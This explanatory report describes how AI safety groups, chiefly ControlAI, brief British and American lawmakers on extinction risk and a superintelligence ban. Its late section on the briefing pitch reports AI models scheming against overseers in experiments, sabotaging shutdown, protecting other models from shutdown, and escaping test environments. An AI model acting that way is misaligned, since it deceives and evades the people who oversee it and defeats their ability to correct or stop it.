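# AI Safety Groups' Campaigns to Brief Legislators

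## What is a legislator briefing campaign, and who runs them?

Since 2023, groups that worry about losing control of advanced AI have been asking lawmakers for private meetings, mostly in the United Kingdom and the United States. In these meetings they warn that AI could cause human extinction and ask the lawmaker to take a public position on this risk. ControlAI, a British non-profit, runs the best documented campaign. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most fields. By September 2026, lawmakers in both countries were seeking to legislate such a ban, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

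In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, describes a meeting on a busy day at Portcullis House, the Westminster building where MPs have offices and receive visitors. The short meeting was already running late when the MP offered to fetch coffee. García Martínez saw the queue and declined, but her colleague asked for a black americano. The MP queued for five minutes while the campaigners talked to the MP's staffer, and García Martínez regretted the order. Her colleague told her afterwards that visitors who have no time for coffee look as if they just want to make a sale and leave.

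A briefing campaign differs from ordinary lobbying mainly in how standardised it is. The campaigners hold many similar meetings, usually lasting 30 to 45 minutes, and give much the same explanation in each. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) advises keeping about 80% of the pitch fixed and using the rest to try out new arguments. Campaigners end each meeting with the same request, which they call the ask, and keep count of the briefings. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 first briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staff alone. MPs made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%, with the rest coming from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

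ControlAI asks British lawmakers to publicly support a short campaign statement, and it mainly tracks the number who agree. That number had reached 125 by May 2026, according to an assessment co-written by lgonza of Torchbearer Community, a group with close ties to ControlAI. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour compare the process to a company's sales funnel. They like hard numbers because a new graduate can work on raising one with "no danger" of self-deception about progress. That seems right about the number of signatures, but the count doesn't show whether signatures bring a ban any closer.

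### What a briefing is not

A committee invites experts to testify and chooses the questions, and the exchange goes on the public record. Campaigners request briefings themselves, and lawmakers may speak more freely in them; García Martínez once made a parliamentarian uneasy by taking notes too eagerly. Briefings can also lead to testimony. ControlAI says its briefings in Canada led to a series of parliamentary hearings, where its staff testified alongside outside experts.

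Closed-door advice to ministers reaches the people who run policy, and lgonza and a co-author found in official disclosures that technology companies concentrate on it. ControlAI has briefed the Prime Minister's office too, but most of its meetings are with backbenchers (MPs who hold no government post) and peers, who can't change policy alone but can speak about it in public. ControlAI prefers this approach partly on principle. Its paper *Designing the DIP* attacks an older AI safety strategy of placing trusted people in influential jobs at AI companies and in government, arguing that it leaves the public uninformed and without a say. The paper singles out Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, though this is a hostile account from a rival.

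In a mass letter-writing campaign, by contrast, large numbers of constituents do the persuading. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a climate campaign that began in 2005, got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. ControlAI does some of this too, through an online form that finds a citizen's representatives and helps to send them a message. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) reports more than 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers and lists them separately from the briefings. The two methods mix in practice, since an MP who has received a dozen worried emails may be more willing to accept a meeting.

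### Why lawmakers take the meeting

British lawmakers have very few staff. García Martínez says MPs typically employ three to five people, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures usually have two to four staffers. Peers often have fewer still, and some have none. Offices this small can't spare anyone to read up on AI, so a free 45-minute explanation is useful to them. García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in the subject, but this was slow, so she started requesting meetings without any prior contact. More parliamentarians agreed than she had expected.

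She judged that 80 to 85% of the first 70 or so parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used a chatbot occasionally, for example to help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". The percentage is her impression. She reports no questionnaire, and she met only people who agreed to see her. It's hard to know which way that biases the figure. Her early search for interested parliamentarians should have brought in better-informed people than average, while the offer of a basic explanation would attract those who felt they needed one. The figure also dates from late 2024 to May 2025, and AI has been in the news a great deal since.

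A congressional office in Washington has a hierarchy of policy staff who take most of the meetings: a chief of staff, a legislative director, legislative assistants, legislative correspondents, and interns and fellows. In May and June 2023, a campaigner who writes as Orpheus held some 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers, mostly assistants and correspondents, and got introductions to two members of Congress. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes the staffers as curious, grateful for answers to basic questions, and busy with about a hundred other priorities. The pattern was similar in ControlAI's later American campaign, which briefed more than 90 offices but only 18 members of Congress.

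What a campaign can ask for depends on whether it is briefing a legislator or a staffer. A British peer can agree to support a statement during the meeting. A staffer can't commit the member to anything and has to pass the request up through the office, so the campaigner depends on how well someone else retells the argument. Comparing "briefings" across the two countries therefore needs some care.

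### The extinction statement and the meaning of superintelligence

Nearly every briefing relies on a single sentence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Orpheus, who helped to draft it, started citing it to congressional staff once it came out. In Britain, García Martínez gives lawmakers the list of signatories to read. The statement includes no probability, date or remedy, and is useful to campaigners because of who signed it.

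Miotti and colleagues write that ControlAI has met lawmakers over 300 times, and that most of the lawmakers had never heard of the statement before they met. They concede that one signature from years ago doesn't impress politicians much, because politicians would expect people with such a fear to keep talking about it.

"Superintelligence" is a less settled term. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* uses it for systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined, while the group's home page describes AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, written for a radio station's website in September 2026, refers to swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control. Courts could not apply these descriptions, which are meant for the public.

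Draft laws need more exact definitions, and the British and American ones differ. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the UK bill's definition is an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can subvert or sideline the relevant human authorities. Because this definition is based on consequences rather than intelligence, a narrow system that was good enough at hacking might qualify. The American definition, as summarized by Sanders and Casar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a much lower threshold than any on ControlAI's website. Two lawmakers who both support "a ban on superintelligence" may therefore have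 quite different systems in mind.

### What a lawmaker can do afterwards

The easiest response to a briefing is to sign a statement, which has no legal force and takes no parliamentary time but puts the legislator's name on a public list. ControlAI's UK statement is milder than its reputation and doesn't mention a ban. Its signatories say that scientists and company chiefs have called extinction risk a priority, praise specialised AI, warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised.

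A debate takes more effort. Members of either House can seek time to discuss a subject, and a minister then has to reply on the record, though the government need not change anything. An amendment is a proposed change to a bill already going through Parliament. It appeals to campaigners because the government wants the bill to pass and has to deal with the amendment in some way. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* describes how Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, used an amendment in 2026 to propose a last-resort power to halt a runaway AI system.

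A private member's bill comes from a lawmaker who is not a minister. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced one to prohibit superintelligence, based on a draft by ControlAI. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, such bills rarely become law and often serve to draw attention to an issue and put pressure on the government. One way for an MP to introduce a bill is the Ten Minute Rule. The MP speaks for up to ten minutes in the Commons, one opponent may speak for the same time, and the House then decides whether to allow the bill. If it does, the bill gets only a title and a date for its second reading, which is its first real debate. Parliament scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill for 13 November 2026. A bill without government support usually runs out of time at that stage or soon after.

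Select committees operate separately from briefing campaigns. They are cross-party groups that take evidence on a subject and publish recommendations. The government normally replies in writing but doesn't have to accept them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, chaired by Sobel and with members from both Houses, called for a new AI bill in a September 2026 report.

Any member of Congress can introduce a bill whenever their chamber is in session, so introduction alone signals little. Bills then go to a committee, and most get no further. The House and Senate versions of the superintelligence ban both went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

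### The groups

ControlAI, led by its founder and chief executive Andrea Miotti, ran its campaigns in several countries with fewer than 15 people during the period covered by its 2025 impact report. Torchbearer Community trains volunteers to approach lawmakers with the same method. Some ControlAI staff founded it and belong to it, so its members' assessments of ControlAI's results may not be independent.

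The other groups have separate origins. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington non-profit that started in 2023, lobbied Congress for mandatory safety rules and drafted model legislation. It is separate from the similarly named Center for AI Safety. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that also started in 2023, wants an international pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Its volunteers hold street protests and visit and write to lawmakers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is much older. It spent most of its history on technical research on how to control smarter-than-human AI, and has since turned to warning the public and governments.

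### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI calls its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan, or DIP. The first step is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, including a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on precursors such as automated AI research, and a licensing system for advanced AI. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and persuade each of them to take a stance on those policies. National laws would come first, followed by an international agreement. ControlAI publishes the plan so that anyone can carry it out, and in *How to Help* it offers a call with its staff to those who have contacted more than five officials.

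The public stance matters because it creates what ControlAI calls common knowledge. If forty MPs privately worry about superintelligence but each assumes the others would laugh, none of them will raise it. Once they see one another's names on a list, each knows that the others also know of the risk, and speaking up becomes much safer. Every new name should then make the next one easier to get. The list also records who has heard the case. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, Gabriel Alfour, a co-author of the ControlAI budget paper, says he would leave talk of practical compromises until campaigners "know that all politicians have been informed".

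These campaigns assume that the main obstacle is ignorance. Miotti and colleagues argue that most lawmakers have never had the problem explained to them in plain terms, and that a single honest conversation is often enough to win them over. They expect little organised resistance, since extinction would spare no party, class or country and almost nobody would knowingly risk it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum essay, makes a similar diagnosis worldwide. Its author estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk, but presents this figure as a guess.

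A commenter on *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a post about ControlAI's plan, objects that the plan treats the problem as a mistake that information can correct, when it is really a conflict of interests. The commenter expects people who gain money or power from AI to hear the warning and carry on. ControlAI's own account lends some support to this objection. Miotti and colleagues accept that a ban would mean forgoing economic and military advantages, and that some countries might need inducements or pressure to join. If those advantages are large and a government thinks the risk is small or distant, it can be fully informed and still refuse to join.

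The early meetings suggested a third possibility. Many of the staffers Orpheus met in 2023 found the extinction warning believable, even worrying. They were glad somebody was working on it but had no plans to do so themselves. Neither ignorance nor a conflicting interest explains that very well. García Martínez had a similar experience in Britain, when a parliamentarian interrupted her explanation to ask what a single lawmaker could do, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She has since tried to raise the practical steps earlier in the meeting.

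## How did ControlAI recruit its British supporters?

From the start, lawmakers could support ControlAI by signing its campaign statement and letting the group publish their names. In late 2024 nobody in Parliament had done so, and ControlAI had no contacts there. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 supporters, according to lgonza and a co-author, who took their figures from ControlAI's publications and staff. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

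### From late 2024 to the summer of 2026

ControlAI's texts give three starting dates. García Martínez writes that the group began briefing parliamentarians and asking for their support in September 2024, and did so systematically from November. ControlAI's page about its British work also gives November. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti (2026) counts results from December, as do lgonza and their co-author. ControlAI probably held a few trial meetings in the autumn and began a proper effort after that, which would make the dates compatible.

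The choice of date does affect how fast the campaign looks. Dividing 125 supporters by 16 months gives lgonza's figure of about 94 a year. Counting from November would give about 83 a year, and counting from September about 75. (Even December to early May is closer to 17 months than 16, which brings the figure down to 88.)

*The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) gives the first dated count, 16 supporters on 6 February 2025. ControlAI presented the statement alongside a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, 60% of whom favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. The timing was good because Labour had promised new AI rules before the 2024 election and then repeatedly delayed its bill, while Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promoted AI as a source of growth. Miotti complained to Perrigo that ministers were sidelining their promises.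 The statement asks the government to keep a promise, so a Labour MP could sign it without departing from the party's pledge.

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians, and about a third of them had signed. That makes roughly 25 supporters.

Recruitment went much better for the rest of the year. On 9 December ControlAI announced that more than 100 lawmakers were backing the campaign, and Hersey (2025) reported the announcement the same day in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*. The Guardian also covered the milestone, and several supporters made strong public statements. Miotti's report, which covers results up to January 2026, puts the total at over 110. The total reached 125 in early May. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, and an MP writing for PoliticsHome both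 still put it at more than 125.

### What a supporter signs

The first of the campaign statement's four sentences only reports what the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement said, so it is true whatever one thinks of the risk. A parliamentarian who signs has accepted that eminent people said this, but has not, strictly speaking, agreed with them. García Martínez carefully writes that supporters "acknowledged the concern", while lgonza and the co-author go a little further and describe them as recognising the risk itself.

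The signatories of ControlAI's campaign are easy to confuse with those of the 2023 statement. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* originally named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as backers of the campaign. According to a correction, ControlAI's page mentions them only as signatories of the 2023 statement.

The second sentence says that specialised AI boosts growth, innovation and public services. The third makes the boldest claim, that superintelligence threatens security, without giving a probability or defining superintelligence. The last calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation.

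A supporter therefore endorses binding regulation of some kind, not a ban, and the statement sets no deadline and mentions no treaty. When the first 16 names came out, Miotti told Perrigo that Britain could adopt "narrow, targeted, surgical" rules covering only the most powerful models, though he added that nobody should pursue superintelligence until they could prove it safe. By February 2026, García Martínez was writing that conversations with parliamentarians had moved on to the case for a prohibition as they came to understand the issue more fully. Some supporters no doubt came to favour a prohibition too, but they can't be identified from signatures given in early 2025.

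Supporters also have their own priorities. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer whom Ahmed presents as leading the campaign in Parliament, told him that success would mean the government formally recognising superintelligence as a security threat and putting guardrails in place. She also wants serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, because she worries that the country is falling behind. Her position is reasonable and consistent with the statement, but few people would guess it from ControlAI's literature.

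### The funnel, step by step

lgonza and the co-author list five steps in ControlAI's funnel: cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. García Martínez's two accounts show what happens in between.

ControlAI began with cold outreach to all lawmakers, according to Miotti. Most of the work after that was following up. García Martínez advises against inferring anything from one or two unanswered emails, since parliamentarians get far more correspondence than they can handle and a reply often depends on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. She describes her own follow-up as relentless, but says nobody got angry with her and some people thanked her. She never reproached anyone for a slow reply. She also learned names and faces, and got some meetings just by greeting someone by name in the lobby.

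Two members of ControlAI's team usually attended the briefing and asked for support during it. The first few signatures were the hardest to get. Several MPs and staffers who saw the statement early on predicted that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", and the first signatories had no colleagues' names to point to if asked why they had signed. García Martínez recalls having to rework her explanation repeatedly before anyone agreed.

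Once a lawmaker agrees, ControlAI puts their name and face on its website. The page for its *Campaign Statement* invites any MP or peer who wants to be listed to send a short email, so a meeting isn't necessary. Six supporters appear at the top, including Viscount Camrose, a Conservative former minister for AI, and Labour and Plaid Cymru MPs. A hesitant parliamentarian from almost any party can find a respectable supporter from their own party.

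Anyone can use the list to check the campaign's figures. A copy from May 2026 has 121 entries but lists one MP twice, leaving 120 people: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. That is five fewer than lgonza's total, and the whole difference is among MPs and peers. A short delay in adding new names would explain the gap. The 44 MPs make up about 7% of the House of Commons.

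García Martínez tries to end every meeting by asking whether a colleague might also be interested. If she has trouble reaching that colleague herself, she asks for an introduction, so that the colleague gets a recommendation from someone they work with instead of a cold email from an unknown non-profit. She considers an offer of an introduction one of the few reliable signs that a meeting went well, because parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time.

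The last two steps depend on the supporters themselves. lgonza and the co-author count 20 public statements about extinction risk from superintelligence that came out of the briefings. A few supporters have also used parliamentary procedure. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* describes how Alex Sobel, one of the MPs on the list, introduced the bill that ControlAI had drafted. Signing the statement doesn't commit anyone to championing a bill. ControlAI's website separately asks parliamentarians who would like to do that to get in touch.

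García Martínez held over 150 parliamentary meetings, of which 140 were first briefings. That left surprisingly few, little more than ten, for going back to a lawmaker to work on something specific. Emails and her colleagues' meetings must have covered some of the follow-up, but in its first year and a half the campaign clearly prioritized briefing more lawmakers over working further with those it had already met.

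### The people who did the work

About three of ControlAI's staff worked directly on the British parliamentary campaign, out of a total that varied between nine and 15 during 2025 and early 2026. From this, lgonza and the co-author calculate a rate of about 31 supporters per campaigner per year. The rate depends on the starting date used, and counting from September 2024 would lower it to about 25.

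Even "three people" may overstate the breadth of the British campaign, which was largely one person's work. lgonza's total for the whole campaign up to May 2026 is just over 160 meetings, including the one with the Prime Minister's office, and García Martínez alone had held more than 150 by February. Her two articles describe most of the meetings first-hand, which makes the evidence easier to interpret. But because other people held so few of the meetings, it is harder to know how another campaigner would have done.

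García Martínez gave about 59 first briefings to MPs or their offices, 49 to peers and 31 in the devolved legislatures. In May 2026, ControlAI had 32 supporters in the devolved legislatures, slightly more than the number of briefings she had given there. Either almost every member she met signed, or many signed without a briefing from her. The second is more likely, because ControlAI puts its success rate in British meetings at about one in two.

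### Emails from constituents

Members of the public can also ask legislators for their support through a form on ControlAI's website. The group's mailing list has over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. lgonza and the co-author report that the British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, and estimate that these emails alone brought in 5 to 10 supporters.

That works out at between 1,000 and 2,000 emails per supporter. Briefings have a better rate, but the comparison is a bit unfair because the emails take ControlAI's three campaigners almost no work to write. The estimate also leaves out indirect effects. According to García Martínez, constituents' messages made the problem more salient to MPs, who then found it easier to engage when they saw colleagues they trusted involved. An MP who signs at a briefing after a run of such emails would count as a success for the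 briefing.

The emails can't account for many of the 125 supporters. The upper estimate is ten, or 8%, and most of the emailing happened from the second half of 2025 onwards.

### Did growth speed up after 40 to 50 supporters?

García Martínez divides the campaign into phases. Getting the first supporter was hardest. Growth from about 10 supporters to somewhere between 40 and 50 was linear, and then the campaign reached a critical mass. After that, each new supporter took less effort, as existing supporters made introductions, meetings became easier to get, and interest spread from one parliamentarian to the next. By February 2026, she wrote, the message was spreading "faster and faster".

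If that is right, the number of new supporters per month should be roughly steady at first and then rise. The monthly figures below are estimates that assume ControlAI had no supporters at the beginning of November 2024 and treat "over 100" and "over 110" as 100 and 110.

| Date | Supporters | Source of the count | New supporters per month since the previous count (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | 16 | Perrigo | 5 |
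| Mid-May 2025 | About 25 (a third of just over 70 briefed) | García Martínez | 3 |
| 9 December 2025 | Over 100 | Hersey | 11 |
| End of January 2026 | Over 110 | Miotti | 6 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | lgonza | 5 |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 125 | Ahmed | Unknown |

The period from May to December 2025 fits the claim well. ControlAI recruited supporters about three times as fast as before, and this remains true even if the May figure is off by several names. At a steady pace, it would have passed 40 supporters around the end of June and 50 around the end of July. But the two counts are almost seven months apart, so it's unclear from them whether the pace changed at 40 to 50 supporters or at some other point.

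The months after December don't fit a pattern of compounding support, in which legislators would sign up faster when shown a list of 100 colleagues than a list of 40. The pace instead fell by about half, back to where it had been in the campaign's first three months, when ControlAI had hardly any names to show. García Martínez's "faster and faster" also refers to speeches, op-eds and debates, which did pick up that winter. But it was already out of date as a description of the supporter count when she wrote it.

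The slowdown may have causes other than a shortage of willing lawmakers. Campaigners may have pushed hard to reach 100 in time for an announcement and collected signatures early that would otherwise have come in January. The pace also dropped after the February 2025 launch, though two cases are weak evidence of a pattern. ControlAI was also briefing less. García Martínez gave a total of over 150 meetings in February and lgonza gave one of over 160 in May, which suggests that the team held few new meetings in between, while it was working on legislation and expanding abroad.

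The July figure doesn't help, because Ahmed and the MP on PoliticsHome may both have been repeating a number that ControlAI hadn't updated since May. Supporters who retired or lost their seats could also have offset new recruits. Of the 32 devolved supporters, 25 sat in the Scottish Parliament or the Welsh Senedd, which both held elections on 7 May 2026, two days after lgonza's count.

Comparing signatures with briefings gives better evidence for García Martínez's view, because it shows that the effort per signature fell sharply. From November 2024 to mid-May 2025, she briefed just over 70 parliamentarians and held eight further meetings with staffers only, or about 12 briefings a month. The campaign gained about one supporter for every three briefings in that period. Over the next nine months she gave about 60 more briefings, a little under seven a month, but the campaign gained around 85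 supporters in roughly the same time.

Several things could have caused that. Some parliamentarians probably signed months after she had met them, and her colleagues also held briefings. ControlAI says that it has briefed over 150 parliamentarians and that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs sign up. On those figures, briefings would account for about 75 of the 125 supporters. The other 50 or so must have signed some other way, such as by email or before their meeting had properly begun. Constituents' emails explain at most ten of them, and introductions from existing supporters are a plausible explanation for the rest. García Martínez also mentions two causes unrelated to ControlAI: sexualised deepfakes had made AI a live political issue, and AI was becoming visible in everyday life. Either could have made a cold email more persuasive in the autumn of 2025 than in the spring, regardless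 of how many supporters had already signed.

In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This figure is separate from the earlier counts of ControlAI supporters, and the letter was a much stronger request than the campaign statement. Even if all of its signatories were already ControlAI supporters, about a quarter of the 93 parliamentarians at Westminster who had signed the statement by May did not sign the letter.

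## What do the briefers say in the meeting?

A parliamentarian who signed after a briefing had usually spent up to 45 minutes with García Martínez and a colleague, hearing much the same explanation as everyone else. García Martínez works from talking points and is particular about what a lawmaker must understand before hearing the next one. The campaigners begin with who is worried about AI and why. Then they describe an experiment as evidence, compare AI with other dangerous industries, show that the public cares, and ask for support.

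*Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) follows nearly the same order in two documents for people who brief congressional offices in Washington. The one-page *Meeting Cheat Sheet* has a timetable for a 30-minute meeting, and *AI Safety Briefing* is a four-page leaflet to leave with the office. Both date from April 2026, almost a year after García Martínez published her talking points.

### Names before arguments

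García Martínez compares two ways to open a meeting. If she simply says that AI poses an extinction risk, the lawmaker will ask how, and she then has to prove an outlandish claim on her own authority. She says she doesn't have enough authority for that as a policy adviser at a campaign group. She would also have to bring up scenarios such as an AI escaping containment, which sound abrupt to someone new to the subject.

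The briefer quotes the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and hands over the list of signatories. She explains who Hinton and Bengio are, points out the heads of the big AI companies, and gives the lawmaker time to read. Some lawmakers remark that even Bill Gates signed. Others are uncomfortable that the people building the technology did, and she tells them she felt the same and wondered why they had signed. From then on she is helping the lawmaker understand other people's warning, which is much easier than defending her own.

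The opening relies on an appeal to authority, with roughly these steps:

1. Nobel laureates, leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies say that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
2. People who can't judge a technical question themselves should give weight to what such experts think.
3. Therefore lawmakers should take the risk seriously.

The first premise is easy to check. The second describes how legislators handle most technical subjects, an approach that works best when the experts agree and have a good record on the question. Here the experts disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed the danger for years, and his name isn't on the list that the lawmaker is reading. Skill at building neural networks also doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on the world, and nobody has a record of predicting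 extinctions. The argument still supports its modest conclusion, since a warning from this many insiders deserves half an hour of a lawmaker's time. It doesn't support any particular probability of extinction, or establish whether AI should come before nuclear weapons or pandemics, which the statement puts alongside it.

Some parliamentarians object that company chiefs exaggerate the power of AI to attract investment. García Martínez considers the objection fair, but replies that scientists with no company to promote have given the same warning, and that Hinton left Google to do so. He adds that current and former employees have spoken out, some of them willing to forfeit millions of dollars in equity, and that several safety staff at OpenAI resigned after losing trust in the company.

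These replies answer the objection because the argument is strong enough without the chiefs, so the campaigner doesn't have to show that they are sincere. But the campaigner does give up some of the most striking names on the page. Torres tries to keep them. He argues in the cheat sheet that a chief who wanted investment would play down the risks, because extinction "isn't a sales pitch". This assumes that talk of extinction puts investors off, which the objector disputes. A product powerful enough to end the world is also powerful enough to be worth a great deal of money, and investors have kept paying.

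A commenter under García Martínez's post called the method FUD, short for fear, uncertainty and doubt. The commenter argued that if officials respond to it this easily, they should respond even better to lobbyists with something pleasant to offer. The argument has some merit, because an AI company can also assemble a list of eminent names. Demis Hassabis, one of the company chiefs who signed the extinction statement, is a Nobel laureate. A lawmaker who has seen lists from both sides will need reasons to favor one side over the other.

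ControlAI sometimes sends a briefer who is an expert. Samuel Buteau, who leads its work in Canada, is an AI researcher with over ten years' experience who worked directly with Bengio at Mila, a Quebec research institute, so he can answer "how so?" from his own knowledge. Even so, ControlAI's statement for Canada comes with endorsements from other researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Volunteers speak as ordinary citizens. Torchbearer Community's *Coordination takes a team* explains that the group started because its founders thought legislators needed to hear from such people as well as from technical experts. A constituent may get a meeting more easily than a campaigner would, but knows no more about AI, and Torres advises leading with the signatories in that case too.

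### Why the experts are worried

The next part of the pitch depends on a line from *The Compendium*, a 2024 guide co-written by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour: "AI is grown, not built." Engineers write ordinary software line by line and need to know broadly how it works. Developers of a modern AI system feed large amounts of data to a neural network, which picks up patterns that nobody wrote down. Inspecting the network then reveals little about why it behaves as it does. García Martínez supports this point by citing Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said on a podcast that his field understands "maybe" 3% of how the systems work.

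She spends time on this because many lawmakers assume, without saying so, that if an AI system does something, an engineer must have programmed it to. On that view, a dangerous system has an ordinary fault that the company can fix. García Martínez found parliamentarians very surprised to learn that systems had deceived users or resisted shutdown without anyone programming them to. Until lawmakers know this, they hear a warning about losing control of AI as a complaint about careless staff.

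The slogan works well as a correction, but it oversimplifies. Developers choose the data, decide what to reward and spend months adjusting how a model behaves, so it grows under a good deal of supervision. A system can also be opaque without being dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, relying on experience of its effects on patients. The worry about AI also depends on the claim that a system nobody understands might act against people's wishes.

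The second line, that companies are building agents as well as tools, supplies part of that. Unlike a tool, which does nothing until someone uses it, an agent carries out tasks with little instruction and can do harm that no user intended. García Martínez often cites authorities even in this explanatory part of the pitch. Here she quotes Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, who said at the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Because he was a serving minister, quoting him helps with a cautious Labour backbencher. She also cites the International AI Safety Report of 2025.

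### The experiment

Lawmakers can accept all of this and still find it abstract, so García Martínez gives them an example. In 2025 she used *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a December 2024 paper by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. The researchers gave models a goal and put them in artificial situations where deceiving their overseers would help achieve it, and several models deceived them. García Martínez recommends Apollo's video, which explains the main results in under two minutes, and often cites a story in The Times whose headline described ChatGPT as trying to stop its own shutdown.

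She advises explaining how AI systems work before mentioning scheming, because scheming otherwise sounds like a film plot. The experiment fills the gap that the two slogans leave, because it shows that a model can act against its overseers without anyone asking it to deceive them. But it shows only that this can happen under conditions researchers created, not how often it happens in ordinary use.

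The models in that experiment were already old by 2026. García Martínez told readers to keep looking for new studies, and Miotti writes that ControlAI improves its briefing every week on the basis of what happens in meetings, so the 2024 paper has probably made way for something newer. Torres's leaflet gives a good idea of what was available by April 2026:

- Palisade Research found that an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 tests.
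- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 180,000 transcripts and found 698 incidents of AI systems acting deceptively or covertly, with a fivefold increase in six months.
- Researchers at two Californian universities reported that models schemed to protect other models from shutdown.
- Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had escaped a secured test environment and then posted details of the exploit on public websites unasked.

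The 698 incidents are the most useful addition because they come from real use, which answers the complaint that models only scheme in laboratories. But they are less than 0.4% of the transcripts, and some of the increase may come from more people using AI agents. Torres introduces his list by saying the systems developed these behaviours without instruction or training. That is too strong for at least one item, in which a model learned to cheat while training on coding tasks and then cheated elsewhere.

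Journalists have also turned to real incidents. Ahmed's July 2026 Fortune article on the campaign cites Mythos and an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment. Campaigners who can describe that attack have less need for a two-minute video.

### Bridges, drugs and aircraft

With the danger established, the campaigner has to suggest what to do about it. García Martínez compares AI with industries that lawmakers already regulate. Engineers have to show that a bridge can bear several times its maximum expected load before anyone drives over it. Drug companies put a new medicine through several phases of trials, and a regulator certifies an aircraft before it carries passengers. She sets the argument out formally:

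1. AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
2. High-risk sectors are subject to strict safety standards.
3. Therefore AI should also be subject to strict safety standards.

She writes that anyone who rejects the conclusion must either claim that the existing standards are excessive or deny that AI is similar enough. The argument also needs a premise that the existing standards are justified, since the second premise only describes them. Few MPs would dispute that aircraft standards are justified, so the argument's main weakness is its first premise.

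AI closely resembles the other industries in that it can harm people who never agreed to the risk, while the company that profits may not bear the harm. But everyone knows that bridges fall down and that some drugs are poisonous, whereas a sceptical parliamentarian doubts that advanced AI could kill everyone. The comparison can't settle that doubt, because calling AI a high-risk sector assumes the danger is real. A lawmaker who wasn't already persuaded by the signatories and the experiment therefore has no reason to accept it.

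The industries also have agreed tests. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge, and a drug trial has a defined condition to treat and side effects to count. A general-purpose AI system has no single use, and no accepted test would show that a superintelligent one was safe. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public*, a guide for supporters, describes the request as the same standards and burden of proof that society requires of any high-risk engineering. If nobody can meet that burden, this moderate-sounding request works as a ban, which Parliament has never imposed on bridges. The comparison supports licensing AI systems well, but a lawmaker would need other precedents for prohibiting them, such as biological weapons, which Torres includes on his sheet.

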